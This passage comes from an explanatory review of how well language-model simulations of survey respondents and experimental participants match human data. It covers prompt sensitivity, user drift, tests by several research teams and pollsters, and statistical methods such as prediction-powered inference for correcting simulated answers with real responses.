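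Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price was random and that the customer saw only one price. The revised prompt reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error was still 40 points, down from 53. The prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, so the explanation of the experiment may not account for all of the improvement.

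Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this problem user drift and propose detecting it by asking respondents, after the treatment, about something the treatment could not have changed. In one of their tests, synthetic respondents with a given age and sex read a statement either for or against making border security a priority. The team then asked them about their race, citizenship, party and views on other issues. For most models, the answers differed substantially between the two conditions, so the statements had apparently changed the kind of person the model was simulating. Race is a convincing check because reading a statement cannot change a real person's race. Views on other issues are a weaker check, since an argument about immigration might shift them slightly in real people too.

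To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the synthetic respondents for more details about themselves, chose one of the answers at random and added it to the persona in both conditions. Adding details such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while adding answers to questions closely related to immigration reduced it. The estimated effects of the statements changed over the first few rounds and then settled, but without a human benchmark the team could not tell whether the final estimates were correct.

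User drift weakens the argument that errors cancel in simulated experiments, because the model may imagine different people in each condition. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, argue that researchers cannot test interventions with a simulation that only reproduces an outcome. A barometer, for example, helps predict rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Still, GPT-4 has successfully predicted the results of many survey experiments, so models can be useful without a known mechanism. That success is less reassuring for a new kind of treatment, where researchers have no earlier results to check the predictions against.

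### Model updates and replication

Companies can change a commercial model without changing its name. Shor and colleagues note that Bisbee's team found significant changes in results as models were updated. A second team that uses the same prompts and gets a different answer may not know whether the first result was a fluke or the model has changed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that updates do not always improve a simulation.

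Researchers can request a dated version of a model, as Gui and Toubia did with the July 18, 2024 release of GPT-4o mini, until the company withdraws it. OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used, and Cummins compared the newer set-ups with the answers Argyle's team had saved.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, avoids this problem. Another team can repeat the simulation years later if they use the same software, settings and prompts. But an exact repeat also reproduces the original errors, and an unchanged model falls further behind public opinion every year. The researcher still has to choose which model to use. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked personas about buying sneakers or boots, using ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families. Both the size and the direction of the preference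 depended on the model, even within a family.

### Defences and their limits

Cummins recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before seeing the results. The plan should state what the simulation is for, which human data it has to match and how closely. This works less well for simulations than for human studies, because a researcher can privately try 50 prompts in an afternoon and preregister the best one. Publishing the final prompt would not reveal the other 49. Even honest preregistration only prevents researchers from choosing a set-up after seeing the results, and the set-up they chose may still be inaccurate.

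Another defence is to run many reasonable set-ups and publish all the results, as Cummins did. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automatically vary the labels and the order of questions and options. If the results agree, readers can be more confident that no single choice produced them. Averaging results that disagree does not necessarily give the right answer. The average correlation across Cummins's first set of simulations was 0.21, close to the human 0.26, but nobody could have known it was close without the human data.

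Using many prompts also requires a suitable statistical test. Helm and Priebe wrote 50 versions of a message about wanting to buy sneakers and compared one half with the other. The product was the same in both halves, so a test at the 5 percent level should have reported a difference about 5 percent of the time. In some conditions, standard tests reported one over 80 percent of the time. These tests treat each persona as independent evidence, but a particular phrase can shift all the personas' responses in the same direction, and adding personas does not cancel that shift.

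Their alternative treats each wording as a piece of evidence. For each pair of wordings, one for each message, the researcher averages the difference in answers across all personas. A computer then flips the signs of these differences at random many times and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the actual average. Five pairs allow only 2⁵, or 32, combinations of signs, and at least two of them are always as extreme as the actual result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, so a researcher needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Adding wordings also improved the test more than repeating the same ones. The researcher still has to judge which wordings mean the same thing.

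Human data can help researchers choose a set-up, provided they test the choice on different people. Cummins divided each human sample in two, picked the set-up that best matched the first half and tested it on the second. With 500 people, the chosen set-up scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. With 85 people, the method failed. The chosen set-up gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human figure of 0.165, but −0.02 in the second, where the human figure was 0.357. A reliable choice therefore needs a fairly large human sample, and Cummins asks why researchers who must collect one would not use their remaining effort to survey more people.

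## What tests against human data have found

Several teams have collected human answers on a large scale and found that some simulations matched them well. The matches were best when the model either was given a lot of information about each person or only had to rank items, such as messages by persuasiveness or products by appeal.

### Agents built from interviews

In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults with digital twins, which they called generative agents. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views on society. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and had the model answer as that person. The participants and their twins then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games and five experiments. Two weeks later, the participants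 did all of these again.

When people retook the General Social Survey, they repeated about 81 percent of their own answers. Their twins matched about 69 percent, or 85 percent of the human rate. Twins given only demographic information reached 71 percent of the human rate, so the interviews closed about half of the remaining gap. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and political groups. The twins did less well in the economic games, where their correlation with people's choices was 66 percent of the human figure. In the experiments, four of the five published effects appeared in people's responses, and the same four appeared in the twins' responses.

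Five experiments are too few to establish that twins can replace participants in general. The interviews also covered some of the same ground as the survey, and someone who has talked for ten minutes about their church has already partly answered a question about religion. But Park's team showed that a model can apply what a person has said to questions they weren't asked in the interview. Researchers still have to find and interview people, though they may be able to put later questions to the model instead.

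### Predicting the results of experiments

Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and had it answer as a range of Americans. Its predictions of the 476 treatment effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training text, which means memory cannot explain the result.

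GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of effects, an error that a correlation does not measure. A charity using such predictions could pick the better of two fundraising appeals but would overestimate its benefit.

The charity's choice may also be harder than the correlation suggests. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can achieve a high correlation by predicting that some kinds of treatment work much better than others. But someone choosing among ten similar appeals needs it to detect small differences. Hewitt's team also found that predictions were weaker for nine megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments against the same outcome.

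### Scoring written reactions to products

In October 2025, researchers from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive reported a favorable result for market research. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the data as 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people rated how willing they would be to buy new personal-care products. Language models asked for a rating from 1 to 5 kept choosing the middle of the scale, so the researchers had them write a short reaction instead and then turned the text into a rating.

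The conversion uses embeddings. The researchers wrote a reference sentence for each point on the scale, from one expressing no interest in buying to one expressing certainty, and measured how close the model's reaction was to each. They subtracted the lowest similarity from all five and rescaled the results to sum to one. For example, a lukewarm but positive comment might have these similarities:

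| Rating | Similarity to reference sentence | After subtracting the lowest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 26% |

The comment becomes a spread of ratings averaging 3.82. Because the model doesn't have to give a single number, the simulated ratings are spread out more like people's.

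The study's headline figure is 90 percent of human test-retest reliability. To calculate it, the researchers averaged the ratings for each product, correlated the simulated averages with the human ones, and divided the result by the correlation they would expect between two groups of real people rating the same products. The figure therefore measures how well the method ranks products, not how many simulated shoppers gave the right answer. Popular AI also points out that the human data were answers to hypothetical questions, not purchases.

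The researchers also removed the demographic details from the personas. The overall distribution of ratings still looked human, but the figure for ranking products fell to about 50 percent. A company that checked only the distribution would have trusted a panel that was poor at identifying which product to launch. Both organizations have a commercial interest in the method, and the surveys covered only one kind of product.

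### Five distortions in digital twins

The 19 studies by Peng and colleagues had much less favorable results than Park's. They covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and used twins built from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on was 0.20, which implies that the twins reproduced little of what distinguishes one person from another.

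Peng's team identified five distortions. The first is stereotyping, in which a twin's answers follow its demographic traits too closely. Another is insufficient individuation, in which twins differ less from one another than their human counterparts do. The two can occur together, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some kinds of people than for others. They were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Ideological bias means that twins lean toward particular opinions regardless of what the real person thinks. The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which a twin's answers show more knowledge and more careful reasoning than the person's. For example, nearly all the twins in Toubia's dataset correctly stated how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

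Much of the disagreement with Park's study comes from the teams' different measures. A twin that gives the usual answer will match people's answers more often, but this does not raise the correlation across people. The questions also differed, since Park's survey asked about settled matters such as religion and politics, while many of Peng's outcomes were reactions to something new. Interviews may also make better twins than questionnaires do, but the two studies cannot show this because they did not test both on the same questions.

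### Competing with a lookup table

A simulation should at least predict people's answers better than a simpler method does. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues compared four language models with a simple lookup of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They used 10 questions on American attitudes and 16 on values in 63 countries. The table shows how often each method gave an individual's exact answer.

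| Method | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

On American attitudes, three of the models came close to the lookup table, and a simple regression beat them all with 62.2 percent. No method could do very well, because people with the same demographics often disagree.

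The large deficit on values is partly due to the scoring. Many of those questions used a scale from 1 to 10, and an answer of 6 counted as wrong if the person had said 7. Measured by distance, Sonnet's guesses were off by 1.84 points on average and the lookup table's by 1.74. Like the copula in the Lithuanian audit, the lookup table needs real answers to the same questions. The comparison mainly shows that the models predicted individuals' answers no better than demographics did.

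The same models estimated whole populations quite well when researchers asked them for the probability of each option. On American attitudes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was then 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when each synthetic respondent gave a single answer. But the differences between groups were still wrong. On one values question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

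Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models' estimates for demographic groups with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology. The estimates were less accurate than those from an even simpler baseline, which assumed that every group gave the survey's average answer. Because this baseline starts from the true average, some of the models' error may be in the overall level and not in the differences between groups. But the models also rarely identified which groups differed most.

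### Tests by organizations that survey people

Some of the most detailed negative results come from organizations that interview people. Verasight sells human surveys, so it competes with vendors of synthetic ones. Courtney Kennedy, vice president of methods at the nonprofit Pew Research Center, says in a Pew interview that the center questions only real people, for scientific and ethical reasons. These organizations' interests justify a close look at their test designs. However, university researchers reached similar conclusions about groups in the July benchmark, so a bias toward human surveys is unlikely to explain the results.

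On September 30, 2026, Pew published its comparison of synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. Smith reported larger errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also describes exaggerated differences between demographic groups and some answers that looked nearly universal.

Verasight began with a simple method and added to it in later tests. In its first test, which Morris (2025) published as *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Verasight gave GPT-4o mini the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by about four points. Errors for small groups reached 30 points, and the model predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so more homes could be built,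 it put the wrong side ahead.

In its second test, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5, added each person's voting history and view of Trump's tariffs, and had the model reason before answering. These additions improved some estimates, such as how people would vote in the 2026 midterms, but made others worse, such as Trump's approval.

The firm then tried to build the strongest version it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the resulting system, THESEUS, which starts with 1,000 adult citizens from census data. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews predicted each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news diet. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated citizen was to choose each answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted the results as they would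 weight a poll.

The average topline error was 6.6 points, but it varied widely.

| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

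The first two errors are close to what a repeat poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Party, ideology and past vote largely determine the answers to those questions, and pollsters have published thousands of results for a model to learn from. The question about Venezuela concerned events after GPT-5.4's training. Increasing the number of simulated citizens from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so most of the error was statistical bias.

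In all these tests, the model might have read about public opinion on the question, or even the poll itself. The 2026 Senate elections allowed a test without this problem. Five weeks before election day, Verasight used GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and froze the forecasts. The forecasts missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They had the correct winner in nine races, compared with ten for the polls.

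One extra winner in 14 races means little. The difference in the margins is more informative, and part of it has a simple source. The simulation overestimated Republicans by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. The squared error is the square of this average lean plus the variance that remains from race to race, so the lean can be removed:

simulation: √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points

polls: √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points

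About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller partisan lean. The simulated voters' Republican lean is the opposite of the left-wing lean that many earlier studies found in language models. Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 election, which Trump won, so the error may have come from the assumed electorate as well as from GPT-6. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the voters whose past is least useful for predicting what they will do.

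### Why some tests push groups apart and others pull them together

Pew and the July benchmark found that simulations exaggerate differences between groups, but Verasight's two latest tests found that they understate them. In THESEUS, simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough. The average errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, all well above the topline error. In the Senate test, the simulation usually got the direction of demographic differences right but made them too small.

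The way Verasight built its simulated citizens may explain much of the result in THESEUS. Separate statistical models predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote from a person's demographics and location. Suppose half the people with a certain profile are Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris and half are Republicans who voted for Trump. If the software draws party and vote independently, half of the simulated Democrats will have voted for Trump. A language model might give a Democrat who voted for Harris a 5 percent chance of approving of Trump, but give a Democrat who voted for Trump a 50 percent chance.

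| | Real approval of Trump | Simulated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5% | 27.5% |
| Republicans | 95% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

Both parties move toward an even split while the overall result stays exactly right, much as in THESEUS on questions about Trump. This explanation would also fit a result that puzzled Morris and colleagues. The model did not make Black voters, young people or college graduates look more evenly divided than they are, although these groups also lean strongly Democratic. Race, age and education came directly from census records, so they could not contradict a person's other recorded traits in this way. Running the same prompts with real people's party and past vote would test the explanation.

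The form of the answer also matters. When every simulated member of a group gives the group's most likely answer, groups on opposite sides of 50 percent appear further apart than they are. Verasight avoided this by asking for probabilities. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* also found that models asked directly for a group's distribution of answers made ideological groups, especially liberals, look less united than they are. That fits the larger error for Democrats in THESEUS.

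But having models give probabilities doesn't reliably stop them from exaggerating differences. In the Chen benchmark, the larger Llama model exaggerated them less when it gave probabilities, while Claude Sonnet exaggerated them slightly more on American attitudes and about as much on world values.

Some of the disagreement also depends on the trait and the topic. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models people's real party and ideology along with their demographics. Party then explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also too closely connected. By contrast, *Necessary for What?* reports that models shrank or reversed differences in groups' attitudes, most of all for religion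 and ethnic origin, though they preserved differences in groups' circumstances.

Ratto found that the same models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore cannot correct the results by shrinking every simulated difference by a standard amount, because a correction that would help with differences between political parties could erase a real difference between religious groups.

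### Whether newer models have helped

Hewitt and colleagues found that predictions of experimental effects improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. There is less evidence of later gains in surveys. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did, and Morris and colleagues found no consistent improvement from using newer models, combining several models or supplying current news.

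GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models in any of these tests, was the most extreme of the three models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* on every measure, including the gap between the parties. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. But it also ranked last of 47 models in the Lithuanian workplace survey, so its poor results are not limited to one set of American questions.

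Better methods have improved results more than better models have. THESEUS's error on highly partisan questions was about 60 percent lower than in Verasight's first attempt. Average error across all 16 questions fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points when the model was made to reason through a person's party, past votes and media habits before answering. Park's interviews and Colgate's written reactions also each outperformed a simpler prompt with the same model.

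Being better at mathematics or programming does not obviously make a model better at simulating people. Mathematics and programming tasks have correct answers that training can reward. To simulate a badly informed or undecided person, a model must reproduce mistakes and hesitation in the right proportions. The hyper-rational twins suggest that general ability can make this harder.

### Which questions, people and uses

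Simulations do best on questions that people answer from a stable political identity and are much weaker on everyday subjects. Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 people on 52 questions about health care, education, technology, daily life and other subjects. The average error was 14.5 points, which is more than twice the error in THESEUS and can easily make a minority view look like the majority view. The firm had already excluded questions that allowed several answers because the model did so badly on them.

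Accuracy also depends on who the respondents are. Across all the questions in Ratto's study, the models were less accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng's twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. Both results fit Rothschild and colleagues' suspicion that synthetic answers are less accurate for groups that are harder to reach.

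A simulation can be useful for pretesting without being very accurate. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared preregistered predictions with people's later answers to 22 possible survey questions. The simulated and human averages ranked the questions similarly (rank correlation 0.71). The simulation also predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four traits tested. But the simulated respondents reported walking a few times a week, while the real ones reported walking only a few times in the past month. The simulation could have helped a survey designer choose between questions, but it could not have told a city planning its sidewalks how much people walk.

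## Correcting simulated answers with human data

A city that needs to know how much people walk could survey a few hundred residents and use their answers to correct a larger simulation. This method, called calibration, assumes the simulated answers are wrong and uses the residents' answers to estimate by how much.

### Checking a model and then trusting it

Many researchers rely on weaker evidence. Hullman and colleagues describe an approach called validate-then-simulate, in which a team shows that a model matches people on some tasks and then uses it, uncorrected, on related ones. For example, one team found that models behaved like people in experimental games about trust and proposed using them to study human trust more broadly.

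Even when a model's answers do match the human data, the check will overstate the model's accuracy on new studies if its training text included the studies in the check but not the new ones. This is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish the training text of their largest models.

The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researcher is studying, because errors that cancel in the overall result, as in the tram example, can still distort a comparison between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly. A regression that used those labels was still off by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. A researcher would need the human answers the simulation was supposed to replace to confirm that the errors are harmless.

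Random sampling can make a check of the model's accuracy more reliable. A team can list every scenario it cares about, such as all combinations of players and stakes in a game, and collect human answers for a random selection. Comparing these with the model's answers gives a fair estimate of its accuracy across the whole list, but doesn't make the model more accurate. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post by a member of Hullman's team, instead recommends using cases with both human and simulated answers to adjust the study's final estimate.

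### The basic correction

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023 for machine-learning predictions of all kinds. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapted it to studies that combine people with language models. It treats people's answers as the standard and the model's predictions only as possibly useful extra information.

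The researcher surveys a random sample of the population and has the model answer for the same people, using their profiles. The model also answers for a much larger set of profiles from the same population. The estimate is then

corrected mean = simulated mean in the large set + (human mean − simulated mean) in the human sample

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents and puts support for a bus route at 0.62. Among 500 residents who answer the survey, support is 0.50, while the model predicted 0.60 for those same people. The corrected estimate is

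0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

The result is two points higher than the survey's own 0.50 because the model predicted slightly less support among these 500 people than in the whole population, which suggests the sample happened to include a few too many opponents.

This correction works however biased the model is. Averaged over many random samples, the model's average for the surveyed people equals its average for the population, so the two simulated terms cancel and leave the human average. If the model overstated everyone's support by another 10 points, both terms would rise equally and the estimate would still be 0.52. A single estimate can be off by chance, as in any survey, but the usual margin-of-error formulas account for that when the samples are large enough.

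For experiments, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) applies the correction separately to the treatment and control groups. Suppose simulated support is 60 percent in the control group and 72 percent in the group that reads a message. If the model overestimates real people's support by 10 points in the control group and 18 points in the treatment group, the corrected figures are 50 and 54 percent, and the estimated effect falls from 12 points to 4. On average, this removes both exaggerated effects and errors from user drift, because real people were randomly assigned to the two groups.

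### How much the simulation adds

Researchers can also give the simulation less weight:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean in the large set − simulated mean in the human sample)

A weight λ of 1 gives the 0.52 above, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.51, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's answers. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the part in brackets averages zero. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) derives the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

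Call a person's answer Y and the model's prediction for that person F. With unlimited simulations and n people in the human sample, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F), which gives

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The n people are then worth n / (1 − ρ²) people in a survey without a model. With only N simulated respondents, ρ²/(1 + n/N) replaces ρ².

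| Correlation with individuals | What 500 people are worth, unlimited simulations | What 500 people are worth, 5,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 519 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 647 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 902 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 1,897 |

The gain depends on how strongly the simulated answers correlate with the human answers across people, and this correlation was only 0.20 for the digital twins of Peng and colleagues. A model that overstates everyone's support by 30 points can still be very useful if it ranks people correctly, but one that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if its average is exactly right. The gain also depends on the weight given to the simulated answers. If the correlation is 0.2 and the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, a weight of 1 makes an estimate from 500 people only as precise as one from about 313 people without the model, because the model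 adds more noise than information.

Gains in practice have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14 percent. Hullman and colleagues expect better models to help, but the improvement may be limited because people change their answers from one occasion to the next, and an opinion on one issue is often a poor guide to an opinion on another.

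Simulated answers can make a study's estimates more precise, but the gain depends on how closely they correlate with human answers. In Van Loon and Kanopka's example, a researcher has $5,000 for an experiment, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on people buys 1,000 participants and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The best mix is 970 participants and 7,500 simulated people who each answer under both conditions, which lowers the standard error to 0.0431. Matching that with people alone would take about 1,900 participants. But the data in the example are invented, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and human answers in the two conditions. If the correlation were 0.2 and the researcher wanted to estimate a simple average, replacing 30 participants with predictions would give the same precision as about 1,008 participants,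 compared with the 1,000 the full budget would buy.

### Why each group needs its own human data

Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the human sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that their method never does worse than using the human answers alone, but this guarantee holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that in small samples, a badly estimated weight can add more error than the predictions remove.

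They recommend cross-fitting, in which researchers split the human sample in half, estimate the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Without the split, the same answers determine both the weight and the estimate, which can introduce bias and make confidence intervals too narrow. For normally distributed answers, cross-fitting improves on the human data alone only if

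|ρ| > 1 / √(n/2 − 2)

With 500 people, a correlation of 0.06 is nearly enough for the correction to help. With 30, about the number of Black Republicans in one wave of a major American panel, the correlation has to exceed 0.28. At a correlation of 0.2, the correction would reduce those 30 people to the equivalent of about 29. The correction is therefore least likely to help with the groups for which researchers most want extra data.

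Applying a correction estimated from the whole population to each group can be worse. Suppose the residents in the bus survey are half women and half men, and 50 percent of each group supports the route. The model predicts 52 percent for women and 68 percent for men, so it is 10 points too high on average. Subtracting 10 points from everyone corrects the overall average but puts women at 42 percent and men at 58 percent. The error for women grows from 2 points to 8, the same size as the error for men, and the data still show a 16-point gender gap that does not exist among real residents.

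Correcting estimates for a whole population can increase the bias for some groups within it. Tigre and Souto report that when Krsteski's team made such a correction with real data, the bias for women rose by 58.5 percent, while the bias for non-Hispanic White people fell by 44.7 percent. To correct the estimate for women, a researcher has to measure the gap between simulated and human answers among women, using a sample that includes enough women to measure it well.

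### Training the model on survey answers

Developers can also use human data to change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case real survey answers. Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to match the distribution of answers given by groups in different countries. In the study of laptop shoppers, fine-tuning greatly reduced GPT-3.5's threefold overestimate of what people would pay for a built-in projector.

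Fine-tuning may improve predictions, but it does not guarantee that the model will predict answers to the next question accurately. Tigre and Souto therefore group Cao's method with better prompts. Hullman and colleagues likewise consider such methods insufficient on their own for valid inference.

The two methods work well together, because when a model predicts individuals better, PPI gives a more precise estimate from the same human sample. But the team has to use different people for each step. If it fine-tunes a model on 500 residents and then measures the gap on the same 500, the model may have learned their answers, and the gap will look smaller than it is for everyone else.

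### What a Korean survey found

Calibration always requires some human answers, so the obvious alternative is to use those answers alone. Kim and Cho (2026) compared the two approaches in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, each play about 8,000 invented Koreans and answer questions about eight digital services, including generative AI, video streaming and messaging apps. The human benchmark was a 2024 national survey of 8,693 people, whom the researchers divided into 14 groups by sex and age.

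Before correction, the typical error for a group was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have produced an error of only 11.6 points. Gemini overstated the link between youth and technology, and underestimated streaming among people in their 60s by 64 points. EXAONE's errors depended more on the service than on age.

Kim and Cho estimated corrections from a random 30 percent of the real respondents (2,598 people) and tested those corrections on the rest. Unlike PPI, their method fits a model of the error and subtracts the predicted error from each group's simulated result.

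| Method | Error, Gemini | Error, EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| Same shift for every group | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| Shift that changes steadily with age | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Best form of correction, chosen within the 30 percent | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| The 2,598 real answers without any simulation | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the groups and the eight services.*

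Shifting all the simulated answers by a single amount helped EXAONE much more than Gemini, whose errors changed direction with age. The best correction, usually a curve in age, removed about 70 percent of the error for both models, but the real answers alone were more accurate than the corrected ones.

The simulation helped more when there were few real respondents. The next table also includes a method that uses no simulation. It smooths the real results by pulling each group's noisy average toward the general pattern by age and sex.

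| Real respondents | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Real answers, each group alone | Real answers, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| About 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| About 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

With 80 respondents, or about six per group, the corrected simulation beat the smoothed answers by 1.4 points for Gemini and 2.3 for EXAONE. The advantage disappeared by 430 respondents for Gemini and 860 for EXAONE. Generating a Gemini panel cost about $25, so a team that can afford just 80 interviews might reasonably try it. The error would still be large, at 8 or 9 points.

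The corrected simulation stopped improving because a curve in age cannot capture every error, however many people the researchers survey. Combining it with the real averages avoids this limit, but this improved on smoothing the real answers by at most 0.7 points.

The correction also worked poorly a year later. When Kim and Cho applied their 2024 correction to a simulation of the 2025 survey, the errors were 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE. Reusing the real 2024 results gave an error of 6.7 points. The subject was difficult because use of generative AI had more than doubled in that year, from 13.7 to 31.6 percent. A correction for settled political opinions might stay accurate for longer, but a researcher would need new human answers to find out.

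### When to trust, correct or walk away

PPI assumes that the human sample and the simulated profiles come from the same population. Real surveys often violate this assumption, because some people don't respond and many researchers recruit whoever is available. In September 2026, Tigre and Souto proposed a procedure for deciding what to do with a synthetic panel in these conditions. It checks whether the profiles cover the target population, whether the answers match those of similar real people, and whether different models agree. It then gives one of three verdicts for each group the researcher cares about.

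Even if a simulated panel passes the other checks, a researcher who wants to trust it without correction needs to test it against human answers to the target question that were not used to build the panel. The result applies only to that kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time, so a company that switches to a newer model has to test it again.

To correct a panel, the researcher needs a full list of everyone invited to the human survey, a record of who responded, and the respondents' answers. The researcher must also be able to defend the assumptions that every kind of person had some chance of responding and that people who did not respond resemble respondents with the same recorded traits. If either assumption is implausible, or the list does not exist, the panel cannot be corrected. The researcher should abandon the panel if the checks reveal a serious failure that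 cannot be corrected.

The correction combines a model of who responds with a model of what people answer. The answer model uses the language model's prediction as one of its inputs. In computer simulations that met the assumptions, the bias stayed below 0.03 if either the response model or the answer model was right, but in some conditions 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time.

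The method failed when people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given, as when opponents of a bus route ignore a survey about it. The bias rose to about 0.23, and the intervals almost never contained the true value. Researchers can't detect this problem from the collected answers, so they have to judge from outside knowledge how likely it is.

Tigre and Souto also applied their checks to the ANES and to Toubia's dataset of digital twins. Neither dataset records who declined to take part, so they could not correct the simulated answers for either. The ANES simulation failed for some groups. The twins passed a test on pricing for the full sample, but for targeted groups and behavioral tasks they did not meet the standard for trust. Studies that recruit volunteers online will often fail to meet these requirements, but weaker requirements would let researchers report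 a precise figure without knowing whom it describes.

### What correction cannot repair

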